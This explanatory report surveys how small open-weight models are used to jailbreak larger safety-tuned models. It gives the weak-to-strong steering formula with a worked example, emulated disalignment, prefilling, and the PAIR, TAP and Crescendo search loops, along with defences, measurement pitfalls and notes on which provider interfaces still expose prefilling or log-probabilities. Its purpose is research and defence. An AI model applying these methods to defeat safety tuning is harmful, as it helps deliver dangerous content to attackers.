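# Cheap Small Models as Attack Tools Against Larger Aligned Models

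## What does it mean to attack a large model with a small one?

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, generate text by predicting it piece by piece. Before releasing one, a developer normally trains it to refuse harmful requests, which is called safety tuning. A jailbreak is an input or procedure that makes a safety-tuned model do what it was trained to refuse. People wrote many early jailbreaks by hand, but other language models now do much of that work, and they can be far smaller than the model they attack.

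*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) separates three roles that recur across this research. The attacker model writes, optimises or guides the attack. The target model is the safety-tuned model under attack. The judge is a model or program that decides from the target's reply whether the attack succeeded. In the attacks this report covers, the attacker model is small and open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters (its weights), run it and alter it. Researchers publish most of these attacks as red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses, but the methods would work just as well for someone without permission.

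### How a model writes, and what safety tuning changes

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the step on the longer text, so an early token influences everything after it. When tokens are drawn at random, the same prompt can produce different replies.

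Safety tuning changes those probabilities, making words that open a refusal very likely after a harmful request. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small Meta model from 2023, and it began its reply with one of two stock refusals 96.1% of the time. They then made the version without safety tuning begin its replies with a refusal. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the refusal's wording, which made it nearly as safe as the tuned model.

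When Qi and colleagues compared tuned and untuned models token by token along harmful answers, the probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Tuning had changed little of what the model would say after the opening. *SafeSteer* (2026), which includes work on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, still describes guardrails located in the first few output tokens. These are all small models, and none is recent, so the finding may not apply to today's largest ones. The finding does explain why so many attacks target the start of the reply.

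### Three levels of access

What an attacker can try depends on how much of the target is within reach. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) distinguishes three levels:

- Full weights, or white-box access. The attacker holds a copy of the model and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would shift the output.
- Next-token probabilities, or gray-box access. The attacker cannot open the model but sees the probabilities behind its choice of words, or some of them.
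- Text replies only, or black-box access. The attacker sends prompts and reads answers, like any customer.

The middle level exists only where a provider offers it. Interfaces that reveal the probabilities give them as log-probabilities. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains that a log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0 for a certain token and about −0.7 for a token with a 50% chance. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returned the log-probability of each token in the reply and of up to five alternatives at each position.

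Providers seem to be narrowing this access. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a participant says to expect an error from the GPT-5 series stating that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". On Google's forum, the user who opened *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* reports getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still returns them. These are only forum posts, so they are weak evidence of a policy.

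### Four uses for a small model

**Steering the target's decoding.** The small model changes the large one's next-token probabilities during generation, without changing its weights. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses two small models, one safe and one unsafe, and the difference between their predictions shifts the target's choice of each token. The attacker needs at least some of the target's next-token probabilities and some control over which token comes next. Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on open-weight targets and left closed ones to future work. They argue that a small model is useful even to an attacker who has the large model's weights, because retraining a 70-billion-parameter model takes far more computing than retraining one a tenth of its size.

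**Searching for prompts.** The attacker model proposes a prompt, reads the target's reply and the judge's verdict, and tries again. It needs only text replies from the target. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) introduced a well-known version called PAIR and ran it against seven targets. The gradient-based method it used for comparison needs full weights, so it could run directly on only two of them. An attacker without the target's weights can still use gradients on a surrogate model, an accessible stand-in, and then try the resulting prompt on the target. If the prompt works on the target, researchers call this transfer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, lets its black-box attackers use surrogates.

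**Acting as a trained attacker.** An off-the-shelf model that searches for prompts does not improve from one target request to the next. Its owner can train it on the outcomes of its attempts, which makes it more likely to repeat what worked. This, too, requires only text replies from the target. *Red-TTT* (2026) notes that earlier trained attackers stopped learning once an attack began. Its own attacker keeps updating its weights during the attack and still needs only the target's replies.

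**Sharing a task with the target.** The small model does the part of a harmful task that the target would refuse, and the target does the difficult part, which looks harmless on its own. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies this approach. The attacker needs only the target's text replies. This is not strictly a jailbreak, because the target never does anything it was trained to refuse.

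Of the four uses, only steering requires more access than an ordinary customer gets. The other three work, at least in principle, against a model available only through a company's interface.

### Why a small attacker and a large target

Small models cost little to run, and they run on the attacker's own hardware. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that this means no company can monitor how people use a downloaded model, users can switch off any filter that comes with it, and nobody can recall the copies. Large hosted models can also be used as attackers, as *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025) did with OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but then the provider can watch the traffic and close the account.

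The other reason is that a safety-tuned model will typically decline to help jailbreak another model. Panfilov and colleagues point out that earlier studies therefore mostly picked attacker models with little safety tuning. They wanted to compare attacker models of every strength (stronger ones do better), so they first "unlocked" 22 open-weight models by removing their refusals. Refusals are easy to remove from open-weight models. In five models that *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined, further training on harmful material cut the probability that a reply opened with a refusal from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. Many attackers don't need to do this training themselves, since Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that other people have already tuned to disable their safeguards.

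Attackers who have a small unlocked model that will answer anything may still attack a large one, because the small model often cannot do the job. Jones and colleagues asked models for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Llama 2 70B-chat, the weak model in that experiment, succeeded in about 3% of cases at best. Claude 3 Opus, the strong one, never succeeded, nearly always because it refused. Together they reached 43%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The gain was less with the smaller Mistral 7B, which reached 24% alone and 50% with Claude's help. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that a steered large model gave more harmful answers than the small model that steered it.

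How much an attacker gains from the large target depends on how much more capable it is than the small model. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. Those open-weight models are themselves large, and the models that people can run cheaply at home are further behind.

### How researchers count success

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that ASR is normally the share of harmful test requests for which the attacker got what it wanted, under some rule about how many tries it had. It is not normally the share of attacks that work, as the name suggests. Panfilov and colleagues, for example, allow up to 25 tries per request and count the request as broken if any try succeeds.

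An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose that each attempt on some request has a 5% chance of success and that the attempts are independent. The probability that 32 attempts all fail is 0.95^32, or about 0.19, so pass@32 is about 81%. Researchers could therefore accurately report either 5% or 81% for the same attacker and target, depending on how many attempts they allow.

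That formula applies to one request at a time, so it can give the wrong answer when applied to the average success rate of a test set. If every request has a 5% chance per try, 32 tries break about 81% of them. If instead one request in twenty always works and the rest never do, the average for a single try is also 5%, but 32 tries still break only 5%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 2 chat models. As they made the choice of tokens more random, the single-try rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the rate over 49 tries climbed because more requests gained a small chance of success. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which isn't true of an attacker model that learns from each reply. Its success rate can be higher than the formula gives, or lower if it keeps repeating one failed approach.

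One attack can look much better than another just because it was given more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined an older comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat in which one method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The first method had drawn 392 replies per request and the second only one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. They also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, with a somewhat different judge. The models are from 2023 and long out of date, but the same arithmetic applies to any model.

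Even when two studies allow the same number of tries, their success rates may not be comparable, because the test requests differ. In one widely used set, ten requests supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly did. Studies also define success differently. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) counts a partly harmful answer as a success, while a stricter study would not.

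The judge also makes mistakes, and its error rates may differ between targets. Suppose the attacker truly breaks each of two targets half the time. On the first, the judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, so the reported rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 60%. On the second, it recognises 76% and wrongly counts 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. A reader would wrongly conclude that the second model is safer, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Chouldechova and colleagues, who give this example, add that studies seldom report a judge's accuracy for each target separately.

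### When an answer is not a refusal but is no use either

In *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) object to the success rate on different grounds. They argue that it doesn't distinguish between getting past a refusal and getting dangerous knowledge. A confident but wrong answer raises the rate even though it endangers nobody, while the rate may miss an answer that looks harmless but is useful to an attacker.

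Checking whether harmful answers are correct is hard and takes experts. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbreaking them. They define the jailbreak tax as the fraction of its original accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, so a drop from 90% to 45% is a tax of 50%. Across eight kinds of jailbreak, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Some of the largest losses came from PAIR and a closely related method, the two methods in which an attacker model repeatedly rewrites the prompt.

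Newer results suggest that jailbreaking reduces the capabilities of stronger models less, which weakens this advantage for defenders. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Stronger targets apparently handle convoluted prompts better, and they are also the most worth attacking. However, the study used fixed templates, with no attacker model rewording the questions, so it is less clear how much accuracy a strong target loses when a small model has rewritten the request and perhaps garbled it.

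## How can a small model steer a large one while it writes?

Each time a language model adds a token, the software running it picks from a list of possible tokens and their probabilities, and anyone who controls that software can change the probabilities first. In weak-to-strong jailbreaking, Zhao and colleagues use two small models to choose the changes, one safety-tuned and the other an unlocked copy of it. Both read the same request and partly written answer as the large target model. The attacker raises the target's probability for tokens to which the unlocked model gives a higher probability than the safety-tuned one does, and lowers it for tokens to which the unlocked model gives a lower probability. They first posted the work in January 2024, and most of their results are on models from 2023.

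### The formula and a worked example

For every token in the vocabulary, the attacker computes:

new probability = target × (unlocked ÷ safe)^α ÷ Z

Here "target", "unlocked" and "safe" are the probabilities that the three models give to that token. Z is the sum of the products over the whole vocabulary, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The exponent α sets the strength of the steering. At α = 0 the target writes as usual. If the target were identical to the small safe model, α = 1 would turn it into the unlocked model. The attacker in effect takes the change that unlocking made to a small model and applies it to a large one.

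Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "refuse" and "comply", and the request is harmful.

| | Refuse | Comply |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Small safe model | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Small unlocked model | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Unlocked ÷ safe | 0.053 | 19 |
| Target × ratio | 0.052 | 0.38 |
| New probability, α = 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| New probability, α = 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The small models can reverse the target's odds, which start at 49 to 1 in favour of refusing. The small models' probabilities differ by a factor of 19 on both the refusing and the complying token, in opposite directions, which shifts the odds towards complying by a factor of 19 × 19 = 361. The odds become 361 to 49, or about 7 to 1, in favour of complying. At α = 1.5 the shift is 361^1.5, or about 6,860, and the odds become about 140 to 1.

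At a later token, after the answer has begun, the choice might be between two ordinary words, to which the target gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If both small models give them 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio is 1 for each word, so the target's probabilities stay the same whatever the value of α. Only the small models' disagreement enters the formula, so the preferences they share have no effect. If they disagree slightly, with the safe one at 0.50 and 0.50 and the unlocked one at 0.55 and 0.45, the target's 0.7 becomes 0.74 at α = 1. The text at such tokens therefore comes almost entirely from the large model and reflects whatever knowledge and skill it has.

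The attack therefore works best if the small models' predictions differ at the start of an answer and are similar afterwards, which is roughly what Zhao and colleagues found. At each position in the unlocked 7B model's answers to 500 harmful questions, they compared its probabilities with those of its safe counterpart using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was highest over the first tokens and then fell. The two models' ten most likely tokens overlapped by about half at the start and by more than 60% later. Qi and colleagues found the same pattern between tuned and untuned models.

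### Where the idea came from

The arithmetic predates the attack and was first used for benign purposes. Zhao and colleagues trace it to DExperts, a 2021 method that combined a language model with a small "expert" and a small "anti-expert" to make its text less toxic or change its sentiment. Emulated fine-tuning (2023) used the same equation to separate the effects of a model's size from those of tuning it to follow instructions. Proxy-tuning (2024) took the difference between the predictions of a small tuned model and its untuned version and added it to those of a large untuned model, so that the large model behaved like a tuned one. In all three methods, the small models push the large one towards better behaviour. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking instead uses a pair that pushes it towards harmful output.

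Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, reversed the same idea at about the same time, but without training an unlocked model. They start from the mathematics behind emulated fine-tuning, which treats safety tuning as a trade-off. The model earns a reward for good answers and pays a penalty for moving away from its base version, the model as it was before safety tuning. The best solution to that trade-off has a known form:

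tuned = base × exp(reward) ÷ Z

Taking logarithms gives the reward back: it equals log(tuned ÷ base), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given request. So anyone who has both versions of a model can work out what the developer rewarded. An answer that became rarer during safety tuning has a low reward, and harmful answers are among those. To get a model that seeks the low reward, Zhou and colleagues flip its sign and give it a weight α:

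disaligned = base × exp(−α × reward) ÷ Z, which is proportional to base^(1+α) ÷ tuned^α

The formula is exact for whole answers. Models write one token at a time, so the attack applies it to each token separately, which is an approximation.

The result is the weak-to-strong formula with the base model in two places, as the target and as the unlocked guide. This makes the attack easier to set up, since the attacker trains nothing. It also changes what the attack achieves, because a base model has no safety tuning to break. Zhou and colleagues describe their method as using the tuned model to make the base model more harmful. The basic form doesn't reduce the size of the models needed, because an attacker who wants a large disaligned model has to run two large models.

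Zhou and colleagues tested four families of 7B models from 2023 on three sets of queries, half of them harmful and half harmless, and had two automatic judges score the replies. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful replies 21.3% of the time when a system prompt told it to be malicious. Contrasting the base model with the tuned model raised the rate to 37.0%. The averages for the four families rose by factors of 1.6 to 2.1, so the claim in their abstract that the method doubles the harmfulness of base models is slightly generous.

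Their more striking claim is that safety tuning can backfire, because the better a developer tunes a model, the more there is to reverse. To test this, they trained a series of models with more and more safety tuning and attacked each one. Attacking safer models produced more harmful ones, up to a point. With the safest models, the disaligned version tended to give very short answers, and directly training a model to be harmful worked much better. Raising α also increased harm at first and then reduced it. The claim seems to hold for moderate amounts of tuning, and it applies only where an attacker has a suitable base model to compare with. That base model need not be the tuned model's own, since pairs from different families also worked if they shared a vocabulary.

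### What steering achieved on Llama 2

Zhao and colleagues' main test used the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, with Meta's Llama 2 70B chat model as the target. They counted an attempt as a success if the reply contained no phrase from a fixed list of refusals. They also used a reward model, a program trained on human preferences, to score how harmful the replies were, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of a sample from 1 to 5.

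| Model writing the answer | ASR | Harm score | GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B target, no attack | 0.2% | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Unlocked 7B model, alone | 96.5% | 3.36 | 3.47 |
| 70B target, steered by the unlocked 7B model | 99.2% | 3.90 | 4.07 |
| 70B target, steered by an untuned 7B base model | 35.7% | 3.11 | 3.36 |

Steering raised the large model's attack success rate from 0.2% to 99.2%, but the unlocked 7B model reached 96.5% on its own. The benefit of using the large model must therefore be in the quality of the answers, where the harm score rose from 3.36 to 3.90 and the GPT-4 rating from 3.47 to 4.07. On a second set of 100 questions, the harm score rose more, from 3.14 to 4.30.

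These scores are fairly rough. Zhao and colleagues had crowd workers rate 100 answers, and the workers' ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the harm score and 0.47 with GPT-4's score. They call these correlations strong, though "moderate" would be fairer. Neither score measures whether an answer is correct. So the steered model probably gives more detailed harmful answers than the small model that guides it, but how much more detailed is uncertain.

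The steered large models worded their answers quite differently from the small unlocked model, which suggests that they were not just repeating what it would have written. On BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, they scored between 0.16 and 0.21 against the small model's answers. Similarity of meaning was much higher, at 0.79 to 0.87, perhaps because both models were answering the same questions.

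Success depends heavily on the choice of guide. An untuned base model needs no unlocking, but as a guide it got the 70B target to answer only 35.7% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also tried a much smaller guide, a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had cut down to 1.3 billion parameters. Once unlocked, it steered the 70B model with a success rate of 74.0%.

The attacker still has to run the large target model, but the helpers add little computation to that. Two 7B helpers together have a fifth as many parameters as a 70B target, so they add about 20% to the computation for each token. Two 1.3B helpers add about 3.7%.

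Zhao and colleagues report success rates above 99% on five models from three organisations, but two of the five had very little safety tuning to overcome. With no attack at all, Vicuna 13B already answered 85.0% of the AdvBench requests by the same measure, and InternLM 20B answered 92.1%. The Llama 2 models are the main test of whether the attack can overcome safety tuning. In the one check on a later generation, an unlocked Llama 3 8B model steered Llama 3 70B to over 95% on the smaller question set. Even that model dates from 2024, and the study includes no reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

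### Easier ways to attack an open-weight model

Steering requires the target's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step, and the models must divide text into the same tokens. Zhao and colleagues point to techniques for matching different vocabularies, but they did not test the attack with them. Both conditions are easy to meet with open-weight models, because the attacker can read the probabilities directly and small and large models from one family usually share a vocabulary. However, someone who has the weights also has other options.

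Zhao and colleagues compared steering Llama 2 13B with a 7B model to unlocking the 13B model directly. Steering gave a success rate of 99.4% and a harm score of 3.85, against 93.7% and 3.73 for direct unlocking. On Vicuna 13B, the directly unlocked model had a slightly higher harm score than the steered one on the same requests. Steering seems to give about the same result as altering the model, so its main advantage is that it needs less training.

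The attacker can instead use prefilling, which means writing the first words of the target's answer and letting the target continue from there. Prefilling exploits the same weakness as steering, and Zhao and colleagues describe their own attack as an automated version of it. They argue that prefilling alone is less reliable. Earlier researchers who forced Llama 2 to begin with a word of agreement got answers only 33% of the time, and a better opening has to be tailored to each request.

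Newer evidence seems to weaken that objection. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models, including recent ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI. A fairly small model, an unlocked 27B one that anyone can download, wrote most of the openings and fitted them to each request. They used 179 requests about clearly dangerous subjects, mostly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request they tried 23 kinds of opening in five versions each, and they counted the request as broken if two judge models both scored any of the 115 resulting answers as substantial help.

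By that count, nearly all of the six large recent models that Struppek and colleagues examined most closely came close to 100%. The most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking, reached 75%. These figures reflect a very persistent attacker, but repetition doesn't explain all of the effect. When the researchers sent each request 115 times with no opening supplied, DeepSeek-R1 still answered 83% of the requests at least once, but most of the other large models answered far fewer. With only the best kind of opening and five attempts, GLM-4.7 still complied with 74% of the requests, and four of the other models complied with over 90%.

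Within most model families, attacks succeeded about equally often at every size, and in one family they succeeded more often against the larger models. Struppek and colleagues suspect that a model's vulnerability depends more on its training than on its number of parameters.

They also compared prefilling with unlocking. Unlocked versions of three models answered 78%, 92% and 98% of the requests within five attempts, about as many as prefilling did with all 115 attempts. GPT-5.2, the judge, preferred the prefilled answers from GPT-OSS 120B 87% of the time, but for the two Qwen3-Next models it preferred the unlocked versions' answers at about the same rate. Nobody checked whether any of the answers were correct.

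Struppek and colleagues did not test steering, so there is no direct comparison of the two attacks on recent models. In principle, steering has the advantage that the two small models keep adjusting every token and can counteract a refusal that starts halfway through, whereas prefilling makes no further adjustments once the target starts writing. But prefilling needs no access to probabilities, no matching vocabulary and no two extra models running alongside the target, so it looks like the simpler choice for most attackers with an open-weight target.

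### Making safety last beyond the first tokens

Steering and prefilling both depend on what Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment, in which tuning has changed mainly the first few tokens of a reply. They explain that the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so tuning that brings the probability of a harmful answer's first token close to zero does the same to the whole answer. The model then looks safe in testing even if tuning has changed nothing else. In that case, once an attacker supplies the first token, the model is as likely to write the rest as it was before tuning.

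Ordinary training does little to correct this. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. A model that learns from its own replies soon starts refusing nearly all harmful requests from the first words, so it rarely produces a half-finished harmful answer for training to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that models tend to continue in whatever direction a reply has already taken. Once a refusal has begun, the rest follows almost automatically, so training mostly changes how replies start. The same tendency allows a harmful answer to begin in the middle of a reply too.

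A deeply aligned model, unlike a shallowly aligned one, can still recover after it begins a harmful answer. To produce deep alignment, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on artificial examples in which a harmful answer begins and then turns into a refusal. This training cut the success rate of prefilling 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer from 42–57% to 3–5%, and only slightly reduced the model's general usefulness. Further training on harmful examples could still undo the protection, which is a separate problem for open-weight models.

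Deep alignment weakens as more of the harmful answer is supplied. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave models the first part of a harmful answer, from a few dozen tokens to 2,500. After 500 tokens, Gemma 2 9B almost never refused, while a version with deep alignment refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the test set. Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model from 2025, refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens. Deep alignment seems to move the point of failure further into the answer without removing it.

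Zhang and colleagues propose a check that runs while the model writes. It periodically inserts the marker that normally tells the model to begin its reply, and the model then often refuses, as if it had just received the request. In a second version, a simple classifier reads the model's internal state at that marker and stops the answer if it looks harmful. That version caught nearly all the harmful answers at every length they tried and rarely interfered with harmless ones. The check suits a company that runs its own model, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

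For open weights, then, the protection has to be in the model itself, and several groups reported progress on this in 2026:

- *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) cut the average success of prefilling from 49.6% to 21.7% across its test models. On three of them the rate was 5.5% or less, so most of the remaining risk was in the others.
- *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, its models suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as models with standard training did.
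- *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) reports that, for most of the models tested, prefilling raised the success rate by less than it did after standard training.

All of these results concern prefilling. It is less clear whether deep alignment would also stop steering, because the attacker can steer harder. In the worked example, suppose that better training lowers the target's probability of "comply" from 0.02 to 0.0001. The steered probability is then only about 3% at α = 1, but it is 41% at α = 1.5 and 93% at α = 2. Stronger steering also magnifies every trivial difference between the small models, and the text may become worse. If the target's probabilities favor refusal throughout the answer, the steering has to keep overriding them, and the attacker gets less of the large model's ability. So deep alignment might make steering less worthwhile even where it doesn't prevent it. This conclusion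 is inferred from the formula, and an experiment could prove it wrong.

Zhao and colleagues tried one defence against their own attack, weak-to-strong jailbreaking, and it did little. They trained Llama 2 13B to make a set of known harmful answers less likely, which hardly affected its other abilities. In their introduction, they say that this reduces the attack success rate by 20%. In their detailed results, the success rate of weak-to-strong jailbreaking fell by 5 to 10 points, from about 99%. The drop was 20 to 40 points for a different attack, which varies the randomness of the model's replies.

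### What public interfaces still allow

A company that keeps its weights private can defend itself more simply by withholding next-token probabilities and prefilling. An attacker could use these to control the next token. The main providers have restricted both, at least on their newest models.

Anthropic's older help page *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends prefilling to fix the format of a reply or keep a character consistent. Anthropic's current reference pages still describe the feature, but the company says some models now return an error when a request ends with a partial answer. The software vendor Agno dates the change to Claude 4.6 in its release note *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, those models keep the restriction from Claude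 Opus 5, along with limits on randomness settings, and the *migration guide* for Fable 5.1 lists the same error. Other companies may still allow prefilling, since Struppek and colleagues noted in February 2026 that several providers' interfaces supported it.

The evidence on log-probabilities comes mostly from users on the companies' forums and is less consistent. One participant in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says that OpenAI has not offered them on any reasoning model since o1-preview. However, the user who started the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* in January 2026 could still get them from both models by switching reasoning off. According to an error message quoted in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, preview versions of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support log-probabilities, although they had worked until that day. A follow-up post reports that Gemini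 2.5 had stopped returning them too, but the user who posted *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* was still getting them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so access may have varied over time or between versions.

An interface that returns probabilities may show them for only the few most likely tokens, but the steering formula uses the probabilities of all tokens. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the top five would be enough for their attack. Zhao and colleagues found that the unlocked model's most likely tokens are mostly among the safe model's top ten, so even a short list might be more useful to an attacker than it appears.

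### The same mathematics with only text replies

Withholding probabilities does not rule out every attack of this general kind. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, apply the mathematics to the prompt. In their version, a small attacker model adds words to a harmful request. It earns a reward when the addition makes the target more likely to answer, and pays a penalty for moving away from the text it would naturally write. The ideal attacker has the same form as the tuned model in emulated disalignment:

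ideal attacker = ordinary attacker × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

β sets how heavily the penalty counts. Sampling from this ideal attacker directly is too hard in practice, so Beetham and colleagues approximate it by taking N additions from an ordinary model and keeping the best. They prove that the shortfall from the ideal is at most the KL divergence between the ideal and the ordinary attacker, divided by N − 1. More attempts therefore always tighten the guarantee. If the ordinary attacker almost never writes anything useful, though, the divergence is large and N may have to be enormous.

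The attacker was GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with no further training. Averaged over six target models, it succeeded on 33% of requests with one attempt, 60% with ten and 79% with a hundred. A gradient-based method reached 86% with a single prompt, but finding that prompt took about 15 minutes, while GPT-2 needed less than a tenth of a second for each attempt. The main targets were small models from 2023, such as Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B. Some of the gain from extra attempts may be due to repetition alone, since Chouldechova and colleagues got Llama 2 7B Chat to answer most harmful requests by repeating them.

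Beetham and colleagues use the same framework to define a safety margin called the Safety-Net. It is the difference between the unsafe reward a fully unsafe model would earn and the reward an attacker can reach starting from the safety-tuned model. A larger margin means the model is harder to jailbreak, and in a first experiment their estimate of the margin correlated with measured success rates. Their theorem gives only an upper limit on the margin, so a model that scores well could still have very little protection.

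## How does a small model search for a prompt that works?

An attacker who cannot reach the target's probabilities can still change the prompt. In the GPT-2 attack by Beetham and colleagues, the small model writes many additions to a request and tries them all, but the result of one attempt has no effect on the next. Most attacks of this kind make more use of the target's replies. They run a loop:

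1. The attacker model receives a harmful request, with instructions to get the target to answer it, and writes a prompt.
2. The target replies.
3. The judge compares the reply with the original request and scores it.
4. The software adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker's input, and the attacker writes a new prompt.

The loop ends when the judge marks an attempt as successful or the attempts run out. The attacker's weights don't change during the search, so its information about the target exists only as text in its input and is lost when the search ends. The attacker only has to find another way to phrase the request, without being able to carry it out itself, which is probably why a model much weaker than the target can succeed.

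### PAIR, TAP and Crescendo

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) dates from October 2023 and is close to the plain loop. The attacker keeps every earlier prompt, reply and score, and writes a short assessment of its progress with each new prompt. Each prompt starts a new conversation with the target, so the target has no record of earlier attempts. PAIR normally runs 30 of these searches in parallel with at most three attempts in each, so one harmful request takes at most 90 queries (prompts sent to the target).

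The searches are short because longer ones helped little. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, most successes came on the first or second attempt, and attackers that ran for more than 50 attempts did worse because they got stuck repeating themselves. Because a first attempt has no feedback to use, much of PAIR's success seems to come from making 30 fresh starts, and less from learning from the target's responses.

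Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) extended PAIR into a branching search called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round, the attacker writes four revisions of every prompt still in play. Before the target receives them, the judge removes any that are off-topic, meaning they no longer seek the same thing as the original request. The target answers the rest, the judge scores the answers from 1 to 10, and only the ten best prompts go on to the next round, each with the history of its own branch. The search runs for at most ten rounds. If the judge removed nothing as off-topic and no prompt worked, the target would receive 4 prompts in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the other eight, for a total of 340.

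Crescendo spreads the request over a conversation. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) begin with a harmless question on a related subject, then build each later question on the target's latest reply. Here the attack depends on the target having the earlier conversation in its context. In the automated version, the attacker sees the target's latest reply and keeps a log of its questions, their scores and short summaries of the earlier replies. If the target refuses, the software deletes the refused question from the target's copy of the conversation but keeps it in the attacker's log. The target then responds as if it had never refused, while the attacker can use the log to avoid another refusal. Each conversation has ten rounds, and a refusal counts as a round in the published algorithm, so ten conversations use at most 100 queries.

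| | PAIR | TAP | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker remembers | Its prompts, the replies and the scores | The same, for its own branch only | Its questions, the scores and summaries of the replies |
| What the target remembers | Nothing | Nothing | The conversation, without refused questions |
| What the search discards | Each history, after three attempts | Off-topic prompts, then all but the ten best | Refused questions, on the target's side only |
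| Most queries per request | 90 | 340 | 100, over ten conversations |
| Attacker in the main tests | Mixtral 8x7B | Vicuna 13B | GPT-4 |

Russinovich and his coauthors tested how much the earlier turns matter by using three questions to get Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. After the first two questions, the probability that the model would comply with the third was 99.9%. Without the first question, it was 17.3%. When the last question named the swear word instead of referring to the model's own text, the probability fell below 1%. The model seems to comply mainly because the request builds on what it has already written, although this is one example on one model from 2023.

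### What the original tests found

With Mixtral as the attacker, PAIR jailbroke Vicuna 13B on 88% of 100 requests, Gemini Pro on 73% and GPT-4 on 48%. It succeeded on only 4% against Llama 2 7B, 3% against an early Claude model and none against Claude 2. These results are from 2023 and 2024, and nearly all the targets are obsolete.

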